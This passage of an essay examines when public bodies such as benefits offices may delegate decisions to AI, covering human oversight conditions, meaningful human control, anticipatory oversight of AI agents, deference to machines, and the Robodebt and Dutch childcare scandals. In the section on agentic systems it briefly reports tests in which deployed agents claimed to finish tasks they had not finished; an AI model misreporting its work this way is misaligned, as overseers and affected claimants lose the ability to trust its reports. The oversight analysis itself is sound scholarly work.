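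DeVita also cites cases in which chatbots encouraged paranoia or discussed suicide with someone at risk. These cases are shocking, but they show only that particular systems failed, not that every system must. His argument depends on what machines can do, so better machines could weaken it. The recent emergency-room test in Boston doesn't weaken it, because it measured diagnosis, which belongs to the factual dimension.

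### Hard choices

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang in arguing that whether people can properly delegate a decision to AI depends on how the options compare, not on how high the stakes are. He accepts that people can delegate some decisions as important as who should get a loan, which banks already use AI to judge.

Take someone choosing between working as an accountant, which is safer, and working as a musician, which is more satisfying. Suppose neither career seems better overall. It would be natural to call them equally good, but if they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accounting the better choice. For most people in this position it wouldn't. So neither option is better and they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". The argument then goes:

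1. When options are on a par, the existing reasons don't settle which to choose.
2. The chooser can still choose rationally by committing herself to one of the values involved, which gives her a new reason.
3. Making such commitments is how people and societies shape who they are.
4. So anyone who delegates a hard choice to AI gives up part of that power, however capable the AI is.

A program could easily produce an answer. Kozlovski's point is that there was no correct answer for it to find.

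The $500 test doesn't rule out ignorance, though. A person who believes that one career is much better, but can't tell which, wouldn't change her mind for $500 either. If hard choices are only cases of ignorance, a better-informed adviser, possibly a machine, could help with them. Kozlovski's side can answer that people stay torn even when they know both lives thoroughly. That seems true of some choices, but it is difficult to know how many.

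The argument also changes when a person decides for someone else, as a caseworker does, and not for herself, as the would-be musician does. If one caseworker commits to generosity and another to thrift, the result again depends on which of them handles the file.

Kozlovski extends the argument to companies and whole societies, which have to decide, for example, whether to prioritise the worst-off or those who would benefit most. This version fits the benefits office better, because Parliament or the office has to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant before any claim arrives. The hard-choices argument is therefore a strong reason not to let a supplier set the cut-off, but a weak reason to make a caseworker decide each claim, except where the rules give no answer.

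### Who can answer for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a problem with machines that learn. Applied to decisions about people, the argument is:

1. An institution should not impose a serious decision on someone unless a person can answer for it, by giving reasons and being held to account.
2. People can answer only for what they understood or controlled.
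3. When a learning system decides, its developers, the office and the caseworker may none of them understand or control how it reached this outcome.
4. In that case nobody can answer for the decision, and the office should not have delegated it.

Discussions of the responsibility gap are mostly about who is accountable when something goes wrong, while Susienka thinks something is missing even when the decision is right.

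Critics reject the premise about understanding and control. They note that a minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. Likewise, the office chose to use the program knowing that it would sometimes be wrong, so the office can answer for the results. Huq argues that the reasons for a machine's decision do exist, because people supplied them before the claimant applied, when they chose the training data, the features and the tests.

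This is a good answer on accountability, but it doesn't ensure that claimants get reasons. The minister can be held to account for the scheme even if nobody understands each decision, because she can apologise, pay compensation or resign. But if the warehouse worker asks why his claim failed, she can only explain why the office bought the program. Giving him reasons usually requires someone to understand the decision on his claim.

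Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated notices of debts to the state, is evidence for both sides. The government progressively removed human review of the notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful. A Royal Commission that reported in 2023 established who was accountable for the scheme, but no debtor could have identified those people alone.

One remedy is to have an official sign each decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses such a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee who agrees signs and issues the ruling; otherwise the referee must revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The stated aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

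The signature seems to add little. Nobody can read a hearing transcript properly in five minutes, and the plan makes it much easier to agree with the program than to disagree. The claimant can blame the referee by name, whether or not she had any real control, but she could probably give him only the program's reasons. Susienka also doubts that letting a human override the machine is enough, because officials are under pressure to go along with it. The best reply is that a signature matters if the signer has read the evidence and could have written the reasons herself, but that much work would use up much of the two hours and fifty-five minutes that Nevada hoped to save.

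### A non-delegable core of government decisions

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, turn answerability into a limit on what a state may delegate. They propose a "non-delegable core" of government decisions, marked out by four criteria:

- the decision determines someone's fundamental rights;
- it exercises coercive power;
- its consequences are irreversible;
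- it needs moral judgement in context that nobody can fully specify in advance.

A person has to take part in making these decisions. Supervising from a distance or checking outputs afterwards is not enough, so Nevada's referees would probably not satisfy the rule.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead that someone who can bear responsibility must make these decisions, however good a machine's decisions might be. They expect deference to machines to become a bigger problem as systems improve, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

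They give a single welfare determination as an example of a decision that the criteria typically cover, but leave the boundary within welfare to later work. The criteria don't clearly settle the disability claim. The office can reverse a refusal on appeal, but it can't reverse an eviction in the meantime. Refusing a benefit isn't coercion in the ordinary sense, though recovering an overpayment is. Whether the claim concerns a fundamental right depends on the country's constitution and on human rights law. If meeting one criterion is enough, as the wording suggests, nearly every serious decision by a public body could fall within the core.

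One of the three objections Engin and colleagues answer is that a second AI system could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. They are right if the aim is answerability, since the second system can't be answerable for the decision either.

Another objection is that people wrote the rules the program applies, so the decisions are already human. Those who would reserve core decisions to people reply that these are the ones for which nobody could write adequate rules beforehand. But this is true only of decisions that need judgement in context. Suppose the law says a claimant must have paid contributions in two of the last three years. Losing his income under that rule could be irreversible and might affect a fundamental right, but applying the rule takes no judgement, so the reply gives no reason to have a person make the decision.

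They think the strongest objection is that a well-designed program can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that such a program improves what the system does without providing anyone to answer for it. Their position is internally consistent, but it relies entirely on the premise that somebody must personally answer for each decision. A claimant might reasonably prefer a correct decision, even if nobody answers for it, to a wrong one that an official has signed.

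The proposal has a second level, for harm that can't be seen in any single decision. Individual decisions by online platforms to remove posts rarely meet the four criteria, but millions of them together can narrow public debate. Engin and colleagues ask for an institution to monitor such patterns continuously and have the power to correct them. The benefits office would also need this monitoring, because a caseworker who treats each claim carefully still can't see whether the office as a whole is refusing too many manual workers.

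### Whether people have a right to a human decision

A limit on the state does not by itself give each claimant a right to a human decision. Susienka thinks there is such a right in at least some grave cases, and wants public debate to settle which. EU data protection law contains a version of it. Shany (2023) examines it as a possible new human right, and finds that advocates have justified new rights in the past with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Susienka names Huq as an advocate of the right, but Huq rejects it as a general claim.

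Huq argues that a right to a human decision has to mean a right to human judgement after a machine has classified someone. People shape every machine decision through its design, so a right to human involvement of any kind would be trivial. The best example in favour of such a right is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious employee looked into it.

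Huq finds her case troubling but thinks that a general right would do more harm than good, for these reasons:

- Reviewers add mistakes as well as removing them. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Several studies also found that when probation officers overrode risk scores, predictions became less accurate.
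- Limiting review to people the machine has refused doesn't solve this. People whom it rightly refused will appeal too, wealth and education will probably affect who does, and the reviewer can't easily tell who is honest.
- Where the law lists the facts that count, a claimant who brings up other facts can't change the result.
- If a program overlooks something important, correcting the program helps everyone, whereas correcting one result helps one person.

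He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would incorporate due process, privacy and equality.

The evidence about reviewers is weaker for disability claims than for crime, because probation scores predict reoffending, which someone can later check. Huq also accepts that differences between judges alone don't prove a system is flawed. Correcting the program may take a year, during which Catherine Taylor has nowhere to live. Huq's proposal allows audits and checks of individual results, but it doesn't let her insist on dealing with a person.

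His point about the harm done by reserving decisions to people is harder to answer. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer. None of the four arguments supports the city's decision, since choosing which pipes to dig up doesn't judge anyone. Deciding a disability claim does judge a person, but reserving that decision to people can do just as much harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 20 people in every 1,000, and the program, with its cut-off properly set, would wrongly refuse 12 without wrongly granting more claims. Keeping the decision with the caseworkers then deprives eight more people in every 1,000 of money they are entitled to. The office could even identify these people by running the program alongside the caseworkers,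 without showing them its results, and sending the disagreements to its panel.

Supporters of reserving decisions mostly concede the point. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option, and wouldn't stop people from choosing a machine, for example because officials have treated them with bias. Engin and colleagues say that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve results. Supporters could add that the office can reserve a decision and still use the program. It could have the program flag every refusal that differs from its own result, and require the caseworker to look again before the letter goes out. This would help some of the eight, though how many depends on how well the caseworker judges the warnings.

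### Which steps each argument reserves

Nobody argues that a person has to sort the forms. Beyond that, the arguments apply to different steps of the claim.

| Argument | What a person must do | What a program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Decide, give the reasons and hear the appeal | Prepare the file, if the decider still learns the claimant's circumstances |
| What we owe people | Score capacity for work, recommend, decide and hear the appeal | Sort the forms and gather the medical facts |
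| Hard choices | Set the weights in advance, and decide claims the rules leave open | Apply the rules to the other claims |
| Answerability | Decide, give the reasons and hear the appeal | Score and recommend, if the decider can explain the result |

The non-delegable core covers the decision itself, and the appeal if that meets the same criteria.

An office that lets a program do the first four steps and has a caseworker perform the fifth can truthfully say that a human decides. Of the four arguments, only the one about hard choices is compatible with that arrangement. In DeVita's view, the program has already made part of the moral judgement when it produces the score. If nobody can explain the score, the caseworker can't give the claimant the reasons for the decision, and if she knows him only from a summary, she may not appreciate what he stands to lose. Reserving only the final choice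 saves the hours of staff time that the assessment would take, but it protects the claimant very little.

Letting a program grant claims but not refuse them would recover some of that time. A claimant who gets his benefit promptly has little reason to complain that nobody bore the moral weight of granting it. If the program could safely award 40 of the caseworker's 60 daily claims, she would have 24 minutes for each of the other 20 instead of eight. The office would need to be sure that those 40 awards were correct, because a claimant who has to repay a mistaken award ends up in debt.

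## The case for sharing decisions under effective human oversight

Having 24 minutes for a claim helps the claimant only if the caseworker can find and correct a mistake in that time. Supporters of shared decisions think this ability matters more than who makes the decision. They would let a program carry out many of the steps, sometimes including the decision itself, provided that a person can understand what it is doing, correct it and stop it. They don't think a good record is enough, because a program that is usually right can still seriously harm the people whose claims it gets wrong.

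Any office can appoint somebody to do this. It is much harder to say when that person is really able to do the job.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They count oversight as effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. To prevent a wrongful refusal from going out to the warehouse worker, for example, the overseer needs an action that would stop it (causal power), the knowledge that something is wrong and what to do about it (epistemic access), the capacity to act (self-control), and the wish to act (fitting intentions).

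A caseworker has causal power if she can hold back the letter, change the outcome and have the change reach the payment system. She lacks it if her corrections go into a comments box that nobody reads, or if an overnight update restores the program's score. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective corrections pseudo-options, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. A caseworker who must fill in a four-page form to depart from the program's output still has causal power, though the form may cause a different problem.

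Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, including what the system can't do and what an intervention would change. An officer who may override any recommendation but has two minutes to review a file with forty pages of medical evidence can spend only three seconds on each page. He has full power to correct mistakes but almost no way of knowing where they are. More time would help, as would a program that showed which three pages its score relied on, and a list of the kinds of claim the program handles badly.

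An overseer's self-control depends heavily on how the office designs the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. An official who has been approving correct awards since nine in the morning probably has much the same trouble staying attentive by four. Shorter shifts and more varied work would help her more than a reminder to concentrate.

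An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and take advantage of them to do harm. Ordinary conflicts of interest are more common. For example, a team leader whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog has a reason not to look for mistakes. An overseer who must justify every override on the four-page form may also let a doubtful refusal stand if she fears she can't explain her doubts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not harm an overseer's career where managers judge staff on throughput, and that training should include cases the machine is known to get wrong.

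In *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi propose training these intentions directly. In the exercises, a team agrees on the values behind its work, asks whether its solution to one case could serve as a general rule, and then discusses a case that the rule fits badly. Teams in social services and criminal justice have tried the exercises, but Scantamburlo and colleagues had not yet assessed them in AI projects when they wrote the paper.

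On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The officer with two minutes per file lacks the required knowledge, so he isn't responsible for the wrongful refusals he lets through, and the office can't make him responsible by printing his name on the letter.

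All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. Thresholds would be hard to set in a definition that covers both factory robots and university admissions, but without them an office can declare its own oversight effective enough.

### Meaningful human control

Taken literally, the formula also excuses a caseworker who skipped her training, because she didn't know enough when she decided. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses such cases by comparing them to drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

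The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change to match changes in the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The office can test this by altering a file. Adding the specialist's letter saying that the claimant can lift only five kilos should lower his score for capacity to work, but changing only the name of the clinic on the letterhead should leave the score the same. If parliament decides that severe pain counts as incapacity, the outcomes for people in severe pain should change too.

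The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. They could be the caseworker's, the designers' or the legislators', and people who disagree about this will disagree about whether a system is under control. Control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient, because the reasons can be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage. The weapon is under her control, and she is to blame for the attack. A benefits office could likewise have full control of a program that serves a bad aim.

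Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the capacity score is unreliable for manual workers but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The caseworkers know they must answer for refusals but believe the score is reliable for everyone. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both the score's limits and their own responsibility for its effects.

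*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the tracking and tracing conditions to the denial of a food ration at an Indian shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and it failed the tracing condition because no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

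Neither condition requires a person to approve each outcome. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise control from further away, through design, training and limits on where a system operates. Engin and colleagues, by contrast, want a person to take part in every decision within their non-delegable core. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree with them on every fact about a benefits program and still disagree about whether it may refuse a claim by itself.

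Controlling a system from a distance requires checking it beforehand. A pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system in emergencies that leave no time to think, so before the flight he, or someone acting for him, has to check that the system will let him do what he ought to do. The system's designers have a duty to make that check possible. Likewise, the benefits office should test the capacity score before the first claim, and shouldn't buy one from a supplier who won't allow testing.

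One weakness of the tracing condition is that a single engineer at an outside company could satisfy it. The claimant would probably never find her, and she might have no power to change his result. For decisions about individuals, the office needs a member of its own staff who meets the condition.

### Systems that take many actions in a row

A caseworker has one output to check when a program scores a claim, but many more when an AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions. Suppose the office uses an agent to prepare claims by requesting hospital records, following up with doctors, booking assessments, setting deadlines and closing files when nobody replies. If each of the caseworker's sixty daily claims involved thirty such actions, she would have sixteen seconds to approve each action in an eight-hour day, and the agent would save her little time. Reviewing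 monthly totals would take less work but would come too late for the people already harmed.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that AI agents also need oversight before they act. In their example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It declines each meeting for a good reason, usually that the slot is taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group head would never have accepted this pattern, but no single refusal revealed it. The agent followed her immediate reasons but missed less immediate ones, such as her commitment to her students. An agent that closes benefit claims after fourteen days without a reply could similarly disadvantage claimants who are in hospital.

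Their solution is a "normative agenda", which the person in charge writes before the agent starts and revises afterwards. It has four kinds of content. For the benefits agent, these might be:

- purposes, such as completing the evidence for each claim, even if that takes longer;
- limits on its authority, so that it may request records and extend deadlines but never close a file;
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as the fact that illness makes people slow to reply;
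- triggers for handing over to a person, such as conflicting medical letters or a sudden rise in missed deadlines.

After each round, she inspects what the agent did and changes the agenda where it went wrong. Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete, because people often discover their commitments only when they see them broken. The agenda therefore has to allow for reasons with exceptions as well as fixed rules, and her changes have to take effect quickly. The record of justifications also has to be short enough for her to read and written in a form people can understand.

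The proposal also offers an answer to the responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues start from the duties that come with a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions, rather than from what people understood or controlled. They argue that someone who runs an agent carries out her duty by writing a sound agenda and keeping it up to date. If the agent causes harm, people should ask whether her agenda and inspections were adequate to her role, even if she couldn't have foreseen the particular action.

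She has to answer for the harm even if her precautions were adequate. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid when they acted. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. They call the result strict moral answerability, a duty to explain that is different from blame. She may show that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit a gap in the agenda and show that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the supplier also owes an explanation, but this doesn't reduce what she owes.

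On this account, a claimant whose file the agent wrongly closed would have someone to ask, but that person might not be able to tell him much. She could describe the precautions she took, but she could explain why the agent closed his file only if the record were accurate. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some deployed agents reported completing tasks they hadn't completed.

Baum and colleagues' analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say extending it to an institution would take further work. A benefits office, for example, would have to decide who writes the agenda, who inspects the record and which of them answers to the claimant. They also accept that an organisation could produce agendas and inspection reports without controlling anything. They think the evidence on deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet their demands, and that institutions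 should postpone high-risk uses that depend on those demands until systems meet them. So for agents, this supposedly moderate position may at present be almost as restrictive as reserving the decision to people.

### Whether a weaker judge can correct a stronger one

All this assumes that the overseer can tell when the machine is wrong. But an office often buys a program because it does better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to correct it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out an argument that philosophers first made about human experts. If an authority reliably does better than a person, she will be right most often by adopting its view in place of her own, because giving her own opinion some weight only brings back some of her mistakes.

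A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the program is right on 940 of 1,000 claims and the caseworker on 850, each claim ends in either an award or a refusal, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 192 claims, and the program is right on 141 of those. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, the office gets 850 correct decisions, the same number as it would without the program.

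Now suppose that in 100 of the claims, a recent medical letter reached the caseworker but not the program. The program is right on 60 of these claims, while the caseworker is right on 85, her usual rate.

| Claims | Disagreements | Caseworker right | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter missing from the program's file (100) | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| All others (900) | 149 | 17 | 132 |
| Total (1,000) | 192 | 51 | 141 |

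If she overrides the program only where the letter is missing, she corrects 34 mistakes and adds 9, so the office gets 965 claims right, more than she or the program could alone. A judge who is weaker overall can still improve the result if she is better on some claims and can tell which ones. The argument for deferring doesn't account for this because it compares the two judges across all claims.

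Lange reaches a similar position without using numbers. He thinks people should normally defer to a system with a demonstrated advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations: the case is outside the area in which testers validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system plausibly didn't use. The missing letter is an example of the last, but a caseworker's feeling that a score looks harsh doesn't fall under any of the four. Lange also expects few current systems to qualify for this deference, since they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when these exceptions apply.

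His argument supports oversight even for someone who doesn't care about answerability, because a person may have to notice the exceptions. It doesn't show that people are good at noticing them, and the bail judges' poor record with overrides suggests that many aren't. Limiting overrides to a short list of permitted grounds might prevent some of the bad ones.

Overseers can also look for patterns of failure across claims instead of reviewing claims one by one. Suppose refusals double among patients of one hospital in the week after it changes its letter template. Even an official who is poor at assessing spinal injuries can see that a sudden improvement in the patients' health doesn't explain the increase, and can stop using the program for that hospital until someone finds the fault. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts from oversight experts,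 who are trained to detect AI failures. The office probably needs both, since a caseworker may notice that a letter is missing but is unlikely to see the pattern across thousands of files.

People can make some corrections without being more accurate than the program. If a software update moves the cut-off for refusal, an official who knows the office's policy can move it back, even if she would score claims less accurately than the program. She is correcting the standard that the program applies, which the office has the authority to set.

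The program can also help identify the claims that a person should decide. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the program produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has one answer, the program decides; if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people to this set made the joint decisions more accurate. If the office can only award or refuse a benefit, a set containing both outcomes leaves the whole choice to the caseworker. If there are several rates of benefit, the program might rule out a refusal and leave her to choose between two rates. But this method won't catch an error that the program makes with high confidence because it never received the letter.

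These replies become weaker as programs improve. If the office connects the program to all the hospital's records, the caseworker will less often have information that the program lacks. Lange warns that users of a successful system may assume that it already accounts for their reasons, even when it doesn't. And if the program makes only 6 mistakes in 1,000 claims, a caseworker who checks sixty a day will see one about every three days, which makes it hard to keep looking. The office would then do better to have her investigate triggers, unusual files and patterns than reread every claim. This would make her a more useful overseer, but most claimants would no longer have their case considered by a person, which Susienka thinks they deserve.

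## The case for making institutions justify delegation

A benefits office can train its overseers, give them time and power to intervene, and still have no evidence that they catch mistakes. Supporters of the fourth position would require the office to produce that evidence before the program handles any claims. They don't object to delegation or overseers as such, but they think institutions get permission too easily, because the law often requires little more than a person somewhere in the process.

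### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that deal with how people should oversee such systems. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. His argument against relying on any of them runs as follows:

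1. These policies let governments use an algorithm in serious decisions on condition that a person can correct it.
2. The condition protects people only if reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most experiments suggest that reviewers can't do this reliably.
4. So the condition gives little protection, but it reassures legislators and courts, who accept systems they might otherwise have rejected.
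5. When a system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame that belongs to the managers and suppliers who chose and built it.

This argument depends heavily on the experiments, but part of it would hold without them. Suppose the office buys a program to cut spending and sets the cut-off so that most people with back injuries fail. A perfect reviewer would ensure that the program applied this policy accurately, and her presence would make the policy harder to criticise.

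Green sees the fourth step in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The charge is a little unfair, because a score could properly tip a few close cases. But the court knew of doubts about COMPAS and responded by warning judges to be careful, instead of asking whether they should use it in sentencing at all.

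He also points to Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. An agency that talks this way can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame staff for its failures.

He advises repairing a program that needs frequent overrides, or no longer using it. That seems right if caseworkers have to correct one capacity score in five. It is less convincing for rare exceptions, such as the letter that reached the caseworker but not the program, because repairs will not remove them all.

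### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left two junior pilots in control who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the stall warning returned.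 American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish objects to an account that stops there. She traces part of the problem to the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A benefits office could put its caseworkers in the same position with one contract clause saying that the capacity score is advisory and they must verify it. Any wrong score they let through would then count as their error.

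Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. As Green recounts, the three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The police disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, who had investigated badly but hadn't chosen the software.

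Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence concerns public blame, particularly in America, and not legal liability. Mistakes about benefits usually emerge slowly, which gives investigators time to look for causes beyond the caseworker, as they did in the two best-known scandals.

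### Robodebt

Australia used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. According to privacy researcher Roger Clarke, the welfare agency Centrelink took each recipient's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, the recipient had to disprove the debt. Centrelink also closed its older procedures for checking such anomalies.

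The arithmetic works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. He truthfully declared no income while he was unemployed, but the calculation makes it look as if he hid A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total.

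The program therefore collected the data, analysed them and decided that the recipient owed money unless he objected successfully. This left the recipient best placed to stop a false debt. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but it applied the warning markers for these people inconsistently and often let them lapse, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Front-line staff had little say in the program's design. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency genuinely consult them about new programs, give them a way to report problems and require managers to respond.

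Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the first-level tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, so everyone else's debt stayed in place. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal rulings with wider legal significance.

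A 2022 Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and had pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to Victoria Legal Aid, under a class action settlement in November 2020 the government repaid more than A$751 million and added A$112 million in compensation for roughly 400,000 people, an average of about A$280 each.

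Holding individuals to account took much longer. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by June 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations, with seven more investigations open. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector found that decision flawed because of a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, and a former High Court judge took over. In March 2026 NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not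 acted corruptly. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the commission sent neither case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Testing the calculation on a few hundred past recipients with known payslips would have exposed the fault before the first letter went out. A reviewer who checked that the program had divided by 26 correctly would have found nothing wrong. So this case supports requiring evidence in advance better than it supports adding reviewers.

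### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it selected applications for closer examination using a risk model that learned from earlier cases. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The model only selected applications, and officials carried out the rest of the process.

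Those officials could in principle clear a family, but they got no explanation of why the model had given it a high score. The authority and the courts also read the law as leaving them little room for leniency. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

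In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority because the state has immunity. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for keeping the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people on file long after it should have deleted the data. Taxpayers bore the cost of the fine because the tax authority is part of the state.

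Australia had removed people from the decision, whereas Dutch officials still made it, but the rule left them almost no discretion. Even a more attentive official could not lawfully have spared many of the families under the interpretation of the rule then in force. Somebody needed to question the rule and the nationality indicator much earlier.

### Evidence before approval

Green would require a public agency to write a report justifying an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, publish it, and get approval before using the system. Some uses would be forbidden however well they worked, and he puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. Trust requires tests on the task itself, a valid measure of the outcome, and access to the code and training data. He combines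 the two considerations like this:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

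A tested program could check whether the warehouse worker has paid contributions in two of the last three years, because that takes almost no discretion. Judging whether he can reasonably work in that much pain takes a lot of discretion, so even an excellent capacity score could only assist the caseworker.

The office would then have to test the score and the caseworkers together, since good staff can still make poor decisions with a good program. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because this is cheap and harms nobody, then repeating the experiment with practitioners. The agency should adopt the system only if decisions improve and the overseers can do what it expects of them. After adoption, it should keep recording overrides and check them for problems such as racial disparities. When Green wrote, none of the policies he had surveyed required testing people and algorithms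 together.

He models the approval process on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the proposed use, and the council discusses it in public and votes. National agencies could publish the proposal, invite comments, and explain how the final version addresses them.

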